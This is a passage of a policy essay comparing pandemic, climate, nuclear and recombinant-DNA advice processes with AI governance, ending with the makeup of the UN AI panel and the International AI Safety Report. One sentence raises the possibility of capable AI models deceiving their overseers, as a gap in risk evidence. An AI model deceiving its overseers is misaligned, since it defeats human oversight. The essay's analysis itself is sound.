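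The Treasury was influential despite its weak analysis. Sunak was one of four ministers who planned the easing of the first lockdown, and economic considerations strongly influenced that decision. In July 2020 the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk. Ministers heard the case for protecting the economy from a powerful colleague, but they had little evidence about which measures would harm it least.

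### Did the government act too cautiously?

Cowen's account suggests that a government with better economic advice would have restricted people less. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry came close to the opposite conclusion. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response as "too little, too late" and says the first lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020, should have begun a week earlier. If milder restrictions had come sooner, while cases were few, that lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. A circuit breaker in late September or early October might also have shortened or prevented England's second lockdown.

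If that is right, an adviser who cared only about the economy might still have urged earlier action. A simulation in *How to design virus containment policies?*, fitted to the first six months of the German epidemic, supports this view. The policies that best combined few deaths with small GDP losses tightened restrictions while infections were still low. Waiting until infections were high and then switching between strict lockdown and full reopening led to more deaths and a larger GDP loss than some other policies. But *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* cautions that such models can be mathematically sophisticated and still have little evidence behind them.

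The Inquiry had trouble with modelling too. Its executive summary said that modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this overstated the estimate's certainty. It added that the Inquiry had attributed the whole effect to the compulsory lockdown, although the modellers had also moved the voluntary measures announced on 16 March a week earlier.

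The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood. He added that the research paper was unclear about how it treated the voluntary measures. That explains the mistake, but the summary's description of the figure is still wrong. Moving only the lockdown earlier would probably have saved fewer lives, because more people would have caught the virus before the lockdown began.

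Another critic, writing for UnHerd (2025), cites research finding that Britain's lockdowns increased deaths overall. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Heneghan had put his doubts to Boris Johnson in person in September 2020, at a meeting arranged to hear dissenting scientists, so the prime minister heard from scientists outside SAGE as well.

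The regulator's criticism weakens the figure of 23,000 but does not show that the lockdown came at the right time, and the regulator said it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions. A cost-benefit analysis would need to include lost schooling, lost jobs and postponed treatment for other illnesses as well as deaths avoided. A government can also start too late and then keep some measures for too long, so Cowen may be right that American schools stayed closed far too long, even if Britain should have locked down sooner.

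### How do epidemiological and economic models differ?

Ministers could not simply have added the results of an economic model to those of an epidemiological one, because the two kinds usually make different assumptions about how people behave. The standard epidemiological model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. Leaving out the delay between exposure and becoming infectious, it works like this:

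new infections per day = *β* × *I* × *S* ÷ *N*

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *S* is the number who can still catch the disease and *N* is the total population. The rate *β* is how many people each infectious person would infect in a day if everyone could catch the disease. Early in an epidemic *S* ÷ *N* is close to 1, so with 1,000 infectious people and a *β* of 0.3 there are about 300 new infections a day.

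Suppose a lockdown lowers *β* to 0.1 and seems to prevent 200 infections a day. If frightened people would have stayed at home anyway and lowered *β* to 0.2, the lockdown prevents only 100. It also does less economic damage than it seems to, since restaurants would have lost many of their customers even without a lockdown. Economists try to model this reaction by assuming that people weigh the risk of infection against what they gain by going out.

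*Modeling to inform economy-wide pandemic policy*, a 2022 article by Darden, Dowdy and colleagues from epidemiology, economics and related fields, says that epidemiologists and economists both know that people react to danger. Epidemiologists study the reaction mainly because it affects health, while economists also care about what people give up when they stay at home. As an exercise, the group discussed how to model a limit on the number of diners in a restaurant. Each profession was willing to simplify things that the other considered essential. The epidemiologists would simplify the economic consequences and the reasons for people's choices, and the economists would simplify how the disease spread and who mixed with whom.

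Either simplification can mislead a minister. A model in which everybody is equally likely to die can't show the benefit of protecting eighty-year-olds in particular, and one in which people ignore the danger overestimates the effect of a restriction. Adding an equation for behaviour does not necessarily solve the second problem. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the Inquiry that few models try to predict changes in behaviour because nobody understands those changes well enough.

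Few researchers had tried to combine models of disease transmission with economic analysis before 2020. *Trends in parameterization, economics and host behaviour in influenza pandemic modelling* reviewed influenza models and found that only 17 per cent of those that divide the population into groups addressed economic questions, as did 26 per cent of those that simulate individuals. *The role of economic evaluation in modelling public health and social measures* (Rossiter, Howe and colleagues, 2024) searched for studies from any year that combined a transmission model with an economic evaluation of measures such as closures. Of the 51 it found, 42 were about Covid-19.

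Lombardelli thought that a single model of the epidemic and the economy was unworkable, but Hallett heard evidence that it was possible and wants the government to develop one. Darden and colleagues would start with easier steps. Before the next pandemic, epidemiologists and economists would learn one another's terms, form teams and question the assumptions in one another's models. They would build a joint model only later, and would explain any remaining disagreement to ministers. Darden and colleagues have not tested this plan, but the early steps take little effort and could reveal an assumption that one profession considers harmless but the other believes invalidates the model. Some members of the group have continued the work, for example in *Improving policy design and epidemic response using integrated models of economic choice* (Du, Zahn and colleagues, 2025).

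### Why were economists unprepared?

Economists had studied pandemics before Covid-19. One team had estimated their average cost at about $500 billion a year, including the value of lives lost, which was similar to estimates for global warming. In his 2025 article *Pandonomics*, the Dutch economist Peter van Bergeijk argues that economists had studied disease as an economic shock but not the lockdowns that governments would use against it.

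He made this mistake himself. In 2018 and 2019 he worked on the Dutch National Security Strategy, and his team considered a severe influenza pandemic. The team realised that hospitals would run out of intensive-care beds and asked the health authorities for their plan, which was to ration treatment according to patients' chances of survival. Most of the experts assumed that no country would shut down for long over a disease with a fairly low death rate, because that would be economic suicide.

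Epidemiologists had meanwhile adopted social distancing as an important tool. American guidelines from 2017 discussed closing schools, keeping people apart at work and cancelling large gatherings. Economists mostly missed this change, although the health agencies had not said how far such measures might go. Economic models also tended to compare the economy before and after a shock, so they were of little use to a minister deciding what to do from week to week.

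Better preparation might not have led to better advice in March 2020. Van Bergeijk observes that severe lockdowns seem to have reduced world output less than earlier studies had suggested, perhaps because governments spent so much to limit the damage. A minister who relied on those studies might have waited even longer to impose a lockdown. Five years later, statisticians were still revising their estimates of 2020 output, so nobody could have known the true loss at the time.

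### Why did ministers mistake scenarios for forecasts?

Vallance and Whitty's modellers produced forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as how many people will be in hospital next week. A scenario is an estimate of what would happen under stated conditions, such as no new restrictions before Christmas. Whitty told the Inquiry that scenarios "were not meant to be predictions", but that people often interpreted them that way.

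In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted several reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. Ministers used them in public to justify the second lockdown. When fewer people died than in the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong. But the scenarios had assumed there would be no lockdown. If a scenario without restrictions has 1,000 deaths a day and a country with restrictions has 300, the difference could come from the restrictions, an error in the model or both.

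Officials and ministers also wanted more certainty than the scientists had. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said that governments often prefer a single best prediction. The modellers did not always know which scenarios ministers wanted. John Edmunds, one of SAGE's modellers, said that his group was slow to study a lockdown in detail because it was unclear whether such a radical step was politically acceptable. Because the scientists had guessed at what was politically acceptable, ministers had less information about the policy they were about to adopt.

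Hallett recommends teaching ministers and officials the basic concepts of modelling at the start of an emergency. Roger Pielke, who studies science and politics, thinks this addresses the wrong problem. Vallance's diary describes Johnson as "bamboozled" by the science, but Pielke replies in *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that political leaders need policy advice* that most leaders in democracies have little scientific training. He says they need experts to give them a set of policy options with the likely consequences of each. He also criticises a graph that advisers showed Johnson in March 2020, because it in effect recommended one course by placing it, as the sensible-looking choice, between two extremes.

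Pielke is right that advisers should offer options, as Hallett also recommends, but a minister needs to understand some science to choose between them. Vallance wrote in July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times. If infections double every week, waiting four weeks means facing sixteen times as many. A minister who doesn't understand this could choose to wait even when given a good list of options.

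### What was wrong with "following the science"?

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. Vallance and Whitty both told the Inquiry that it was misleading. Scientists could estimate how many infections a school closure might prevent, but science could not determine how much lost education was worth accepting to prevent them. Ministers talked as if scientists had made the decision, which made it harder for the public to hold ministers responsible. Hallett thinks the phrase may also have contributed to the abuse of scientists, including Whitty, who needed police protection for nine months.

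The phrase also suggested that scientists agreed. SAGE's minutes gave its central view and usually left out minority opinions, although Vallance and Whitty tried to describe the range of views when they briefed Johnson. Outsiders could not read the minutes at first. The government began to release SAGE papers in late March 2020 and published the minutes of all SAGE meetings on 29 May.

The UK government published SAGE's papers but never published the economic advice in the same way. Scientists, but not economists, stood beside ministers at press conferences. People who watched these and read the papers could easily conclude that only the scientists had been consulted, even while Sunak and the Treasury were pressing for England to reopen. The belief that public-health experts ran the response may therefore come partly from what the government chose to show.

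### Who was supposed to combine the advice?

Until late May 2020, no team in the British government was responsible for combining the health, economic and social evidence. Under SAGE's own guidance, advice should come from economic and legal experts as well as scientists, according to a parliamentary report that Pielke quotes. Whitty told Parliament that SAGE would have needed different members to do this. Vallance thought the Treasury and the Cabinet Office should bring in the economic evidence.

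The health department argued for controlling the virus and the Treasury argued for opening the economy. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, described the result as a "tug-of-war". Johnson often had to choose between their positions when a policy in between, or an earlier and milder one, might have been better for both health and the economy.

A new Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office then took over combining the evidence, and Hallett found that it improved decisions. Helen MacNamara, a senior official who had led the review that proposed it, also saw a drawback, because civil servants and ministers from other departments now had fewer chances to object and one small group was advising on almost every part of people's lives.

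Relying on figures can also lead people to overlook other evidence. From late March 2020, participants in Johnson's daily meetings were supposed to discuss only data that appeared on an official dashboard. This rule protected well against officials picking whichever numbers suited them, but harms that nobody could measure quickly, such as domestic abuse and the effects of missed schooling, sometimes escaped attention.

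Scotland tried to prevent such omissions with a framework that it published on 23 April 2020. It listed four harms:

- direct harm to health from Covid-19
- harm to other health and social care, such as postponed operations
- harm to society
- harm to the economy

Scotland's framework made it harder to overlook a whole category of harm, but it did not specify how much of one harm was worth accepting to reduce another. Scottish ministers put controlling the virus first, reasoning that the other harms would end sooner if infections fell. Hallett calls the framework helpful but thinks this priority discouraged ministers from asking whether some measures would balance the harms better. The group of officials responsible for applying the framework did not meet until October 2020, and Scotland's scientific advisory group had no specialists in health economics or ethics.

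The UK Government (2026) responded to the Inquiry in March. Its crisis manual now recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations, and explains how to set up a taskforce for a long emergency. The response says less about economics. Hallett had recommended that governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice during an emergency. The government made no specific promise about economic advice and left decisions on what to release to "the government of the day". Hallett also called for the Treasury to model what would happen without a proposed restriction, but did not make this a formal recommendation. The government said only that policy teams will consider findings of that kind.

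### Does the comparison with AI hold?

It would be easy to repeat the Treasury's mistake with AI by judging a policy as if nothing else would change. An economist could estimate that an approval law would delay $40 billion of benefits without asking what accidents or emergency restrictions might cost if there were no law. An AI researcher could err in the other direction by describing the danger of a new model without asking whether a foreign rival would soon release a similar one.

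Secrecy could mislead people about AI policy as it did about the pandemic. The Trump administration has not released the framework behind its informal licensing of AI models, so outsiders can't see how officials weigh safety against delay. If a government published the results of safety tests but kept its economic and intelligence advice private, the public would probably conclude that the testers had made the decision.

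Somebody also has to combine the different kinds of evidence. Britain created its taskforce two months after the first lockdown began. A government that waited for an AI emergency to assign this job might be too late, since a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. It would make sense to appoint a team in advance and let it practise on ordinary decisions about new models.

The comparison is much weaker on evidence. Van Bergeijk counts 32 pandemics since 1580, and SAGE's modellers could start from what was known about earlier ones. They received new data on infections and deaths every week, so a bad forecast was soon obvious. AI risk specialists have no past catastrophes to learn from and only scattered incidents to study, so they could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

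When Covid-19 infections rose, many people also stayed at home without being told to, which slowed the virus and achieved some of what government restrictions were meant to do. An AI company's customers can't respond this way, because they don't see the risk of losing control of a model rising from month to month. Economists who study behaviour therefore have a reason to expect less from restrictions in a pandemic, but the same reasoning offers little reassurance about AI.

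Most pandemic restrictions were easy to lift. A minister who was wrong to close restaurants could reopen them the next week, although children could not get back the schooling they had missed. Congress could likewise repeal an approval law that turned out to be unnecessary, but some benefits would have been delayed. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay.

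The Inquiry's advice to act early is harder to apply to AI. In March 2020, scientists knew that infections were growing exponentially, so they could roughly estimate the harm from waiting another week. Nobody can do that for a year's delay in regulating AI. Waiting might allow a dangerous model to spread beyond anyone's control, or it might give researchers time to design tests that work.

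## What do the climate, nuclear and genetic engineering debates show?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers had weeks to decide whom to trust. Governments have argued about climate change, nuclear power and genetic engineering for decades, long enough to check some of the experts' claims and to see which disputes continued after the evidence came in.

### How the climate panel divides its work

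The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, tells governments what climate research has found. It does no research of its own (IPCC, 2024). Its authors assess published studies in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and how people can adapt to them, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Economists work mainly on impacts and mitigation. All the authors use a fixed vocabulary for certainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The panel identifies options but does not prescribe policies, according to MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service.

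This division lets a minister accept that greenhouse gases are warming the planet while doubting an economist's estimate of what a carbon tax would achieve. It works because the groups can use one another's numbers. Physical scientists calculate a range of temperatures from an assumed path of emissions, and specialists in farming or disease start from those temperatures.

AI policy has no measure equivalent to degrees of warming. A tester can report a model's score on a test of hacking skill, but nobody knows how to turn that score into a number of successful attacks. The amount of computing used in training would not work either, because models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. If an AI panel copied the IPCC's three working groups, the people studying impacts might not be able to use the computer scientists' results.

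### Approving a summary line by line

A full IPCC report can run to thousands of pages, so politicians mostly rely on its Summary for Policymakers. Governments have to approve every line of the summary, but they "accept" the full report without going through it line by line (IPCC, 2024).

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the process. Governments approve an outline before the authors start writing and comment on a later draft. Delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week, to discuss the summary sentence by sentence. If a few countries object to a sentence, they may settle it with the authors in a huddle at the back of the room. If many object, they form a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If delegates cannot agree on wording, the panel can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

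At one session Saudi Arabia asked to delete "adverse" from a reference to observed adverse impacts, Quartz reports. Denmark and Chile objected, and the word stayed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*. These references supported the idea of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. The authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it. Delegates kept the carbon budget but approved it last. A year later, several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income because it affected their position in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

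The authors have some power too. If governments changed a statement without the authors' consent, the panel would face severe criticism. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a compromise the next day. Governments can therefore probably remove a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. Readers can trust most of what a summary contains, but an omitted point may still be important and well established.

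In return, governments find it harder to dispute findings that they have approved. De Pryck considers the procedure one of the main reasons for the panel's high standing among policymakers. But the procedure doesn't bind anyone. After approving a 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

Governments can also hold up the reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next three should appear. Some countries want all three in time for a formal review of climate action in 2028, while India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. The dispute has lasted nearly three years, according to Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (2026). The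 panel's budget has also been under pressure since the United States withdrew, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timing decision until March.

Delays like the IPCC's would do even more harm to advice on AI, which goes out of date much faster than the basic physics of warming. An AI panel modeled on the IPCC would need to publish technical findings quickly and, if governments insist on line-by-line approval, limit it to a shorter document.

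### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Economists who agreed about the physics of climate change still recommended different policies. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, wrote a review for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built a leading economic model of climate change, favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Stern expected more damage than most economists did, but according to the Cato Institute, Nordhaus attributed their disagreement to the discount rate. Stern used 1.4 per cent a year and Nordhaus used 5.5 per cent.

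*Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains discounting with a loan. Someone who borrows £100 at 3 per cent interest repays £103 a year later, so £103 next year is worth £100 today. In general, damage of *D* that occurs in *t* years is worth

*D* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

today, where *r* is the discount rate. Over a century, a modest difference between rates becomes enormous.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | The same damage in 20 years |
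|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $249 billion | $757 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion | $673 billion |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $5 billion | $343 billion |

At Stern's discount rate, a government should be willing to spend up to $249 billion now to prevent the distant damage, but at Nordhaus's rate only about $5 billion. Nordhaus wrote in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively on the assumption of a near-zero social discount rate".

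Both economists' rates fit the same formula as interest rates,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*.

Here *ρ* is the yearly discount on future people's welfare. The other symbols again stand for growth (*g*), the falling value of an extra dollar (*γ*) and the chance of extinction (*δ*). Stern set *ρ* at zero because he saw no reason to care less about people born later. His other figures were 1 for *γ*, 1.3 per cent for *g* and 0.1 per cent for *δ*, which give 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent comes from 1.5 per cent for *ρ*, 2 for *γ* and 2 per cent for *g*. At his *ρ*, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as ours.

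Only *g* is purely a forecast. The value of *γ* depends partly on how much a dollar should count when it goes to someone better off. With a *γ* of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich, and with a *γ* of 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If Stern had set *γ* to 2 and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 2.7 per cent, and the $1 trillion of damage would have been worth $70 billion instead of $249 billion.

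Nordhaus chose values that together matched the returns investors actually earn, so he did not think he was imposing his own ethics. At 5.5 per cent, $5 billion grows to more than $1 trillion in a century, so a government that wanted to help future generations could invest that sum and leave them enough to pay for the damage. Spending $100 billion to prevent the damage would then be a poor way of helping them. The argument assumes that somebody invests the money, that no later government spends it, and that money can make up for the damage, which is doubtful for drowned islands or extinct species.

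Stern's ethics had critics as well. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the discount rate in the Stern Review*, objected that he had ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may care more about those close to them. Parents aren't wrong to put their own children first, and a similar preference might extend to nearer generations.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted. This uncertainty favours the lower rate. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the damage is about $127 billion, the same as if the rate were 2.1 per cent, because the higher rate contributes almost nothing to the average.

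Economists have since moved closer together on the discount rate. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) found that more than three quarters of the experts surveyed would accept 2 per cent. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) updated Nordhaus's own model, and the changes, including revised discount rates, led to a lower target for warming and a much higher estimate of the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. A minister could reasonably start from 2 per cent if the economists also show the results at other rates. But a survey of specialists can't settle how much the living owe to people not yet born.

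The discount rate matters much less for AI if the danger is near. For damage twenty years away, Stern's rate gives a present value 2.2 times as high as Nordhaus's, compared with 53 times for damage a century away. Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by far more than a factor of 2.2. Economists who agree on discounting could therefore still disagree about AI policy if they rely on different experts' estimates of the danger. The rate becomes important again for anyone who counts the future generations who would never be born after an extinction.

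### Calculating the odds of a reactor accident

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear power station was to have a disastrous accident, but there had been too few accidents to estimate this from past records. They asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the odds. His team studied two plants in detail and published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975.

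The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths gives the total risk, if the engineers have thought of all the important ones and allowed for failures that share a cause.

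Rasmussen's team concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. With 100 plants running, they expected an accident that killed 1,000 people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many. They said their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

Critics in Congress and elsewhere doubted this, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the range of error was "greatly understated". It found gaps in the data, weak statistical methods and a summary that gave readers a poor idea of the study's contents. But it thought event trees and fault trees were sound tools, and wanted regulators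 to use them more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

The Three Mile Island accident followed in March. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If meltdowns happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2 per cent. If they happened once in 1,000, the chance was 33 per cent. A single accident can't establish the rate, and this was only a partial meltdown, but it was about 17 times as likely under the higher rate.

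The accident also supported part of Rasmussen's work. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, while his team had found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve turned a routine disturbance into a small leak. The team had estimated how often an operator would forget a step or turn the wrong switch, but it had no good way to estimate how often a trained crew would misread the situation, as the crew there did. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, without serious consequences, and engineers who saw its importance failed to get a warning to other plants.

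Rasmussen's team needed engineers, psychologists, people who knew how control rooms worked, and statisticians who would say plainly how little the data could support. Regulators still use the team's method, mainly to find a plant's weakest points. Carlsmith's chain of premises about AI may be most useful in the same way.

Even this modest use is harder with AI. Rasmussen could look up how often pumps and valves failed, and did not have to consider whether they would deceive inspectors. There are no comparable records of how often highly capable models deceive their overseers.

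### Why the public feared nuclear power more than the experts did

While engineers were calculating deaths, psychologists in Oregon, including Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked people what they feared. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which several groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

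The students and League members estimated that nuclear power would kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They still rated it as very risky, partly because many of them thought a disastrous year could kill more than 10,000 people. The experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths. Other people also cared about what Slovic called dread, which covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and fall on those who did not choose them. They also worried more about dangers that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

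Scholars have disagreed ever since about whether this is a mistake. Cass Sunstein, who thinks governments should rely heavily on cost-benefit analysis, argues that people gripped by a frightening image of an event stop paying attention to how likely it is. Fear can then cause deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany closed many of its reactors, and coal and gas plants replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

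Slovic and his colleagues reply that "risk" means more than expected deaths. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but a town can recover from scattered accidents and may not recover from losing everyone at once. Someone who would pay more to prevent the large disaster hasn't miscalculated. Slovic also thought there was good reason for the alarm over Three Mile Island, even though the accident caused no immediate deaths, because it was a sign that the people in charge might not understand their own machines. The 17 to 1 calculation suggests that the public was right to learn something from the accident.

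Both sides have a point, because one person's fear can contain both a factual error and a reasonable preference. Officials can partly separate the two by giving people good figures and asking again. Someone who feared reactors because they thought one could explode like a nuclear bomb should change their mind on learning that it can't. But a person who objects to bearing a danger that others chose may still object after seeing the figures, which give them no reason to stop. The German example shows that acting on such preferences has drawbacks, and people should hear what these are before they decide.

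AI shares several of the features that made nuclear power frightening. It is new, experts say they do not fully understand it, and a catastrophe would harm people who never use it. But many people use AI every day, while most never handled a reactor, and familiarity tends to reduce dread even if the danger has not fallen. Public calm about AI is therefore no better a guide to the danger than public alarm. Experts also have weaker evidence than they did in the nuclear debate, where they could point to yearly deaths. For AI, yearly deaths are almost no evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

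### Asilomar

Genetic engineers tried to address the dangers of their work before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work until scientists could meet to discuss it.

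About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to do. Lawyers spoke on the last evening about who would be liable for an accident, which by several accounts helped to focus the participants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the conclusions into detailed guidelines in 1976.

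This went well as an attempt to contain a laboratory hazard. Research continued, and there is no known case of an engineered organism from this work causing an outbreak. The precautions may deserve little of the credit, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. In a test published in 1979, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules as such results came in. It is fairer to praise the scientists for adopting precautions they could loosen as they learned more, since in 1975 they couldn't know what the evidence would show.

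Biologists at Asilomar had the right expertise for judging whether a bacterium could survive in a sewer. But the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and the meeting did not deal with who would own engineered organisms or profit from them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. In an essay on gene editing, *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that Asilomar is a bad model because scientists who define the problem as laboratory safety have already decided which objections count, and the public can only comment on what is left.

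The organisers could reasonably defend a narrow first meeting on the grounds that laboratories needed rules within months and that a meeting on every social effect of genetics would have agreed on nothing. But that doesn't explain why scientists went on to settle the matter mostly among themselves, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that they didn't have to. In 1976 its city council halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. Many scientists had expected the public to panic, but after months of hearings the board let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

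AI researchers have tried to follow the example. In January 2017 a group of them met at the same conference centre and endorsed 23 principles for beneficial AI, including one against an arms race in autonomous weapons. But they had no funder to turn the principles into rules. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to cut off a university's grants, whereas the companies that own the most advanced AI models pay for their own research. Even in the 1970s, the NIH guidelines were voluntary for private companies.

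Competition also made the rules harder to keep. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. Those scientists were competing for credit and a place in a new industry, and AI companies now have far more money at stake. AI companies also have no equivalent of Berg's weakened bacteria. A biologist could check that a strain died outside the laboratory, but nobody has built a highly capable AI model that reliably stops working when it leaves its developer's computers.

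## How are advisers on AI chosen, and what can be done when they disagree?

The scientists who organised Asilomar decided whom to invite and what to leave off the agenda, and so determined which questions the meeting could answer. Governments now take advice on AI from several standing bodies, and whoever picks their members has the same influence.

### Who sits on the main advisory bodies?

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose them, the Inquirer reports. Guterres said that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies had reviewed the candidates, but outsiders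 can't tell from this why they preferred some candidates to others.

About 32 of the panel's 40 members work mainly in computer science or AI, judging by the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The others are two physicists, a physician, a philosopher, a journalist, a specialist in AI governance, a social scientist who studies children's rights online, and Leslie Teo. Teo was chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, and now runs the development of a language model. Nobody on the panel works mainly as an economist, although the economy is one of the seven subjects of its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026.

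In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) admits that it cannot yet say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. More economists on the panel could have judged which of the conflicting forecasts rest on reasonable assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI, though they could not have supplied the missing data. The panel may still consult outsiders about the forecasts.

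Five of the UN panel's 40 members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce or the Russian bank Sberbank. All members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel may not recommend policies. The General Assembly also excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work, so ministers will need to get advice on autonomous weapons elsewhere.

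The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, to lead it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on the text. Governments and international organisations nominate a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts.

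The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists 24 senior advisers. Daron Acemoglu is the only economist among them, and the other social scientists include the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The economists David Autor and Anton Korinek were among the informal reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to change. The 2024 rules call for openness about contributors' interests and forbid policy recommendations.

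A minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat it as two independent findings. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because it may be too late to act by the time good evidence of a danger exists.

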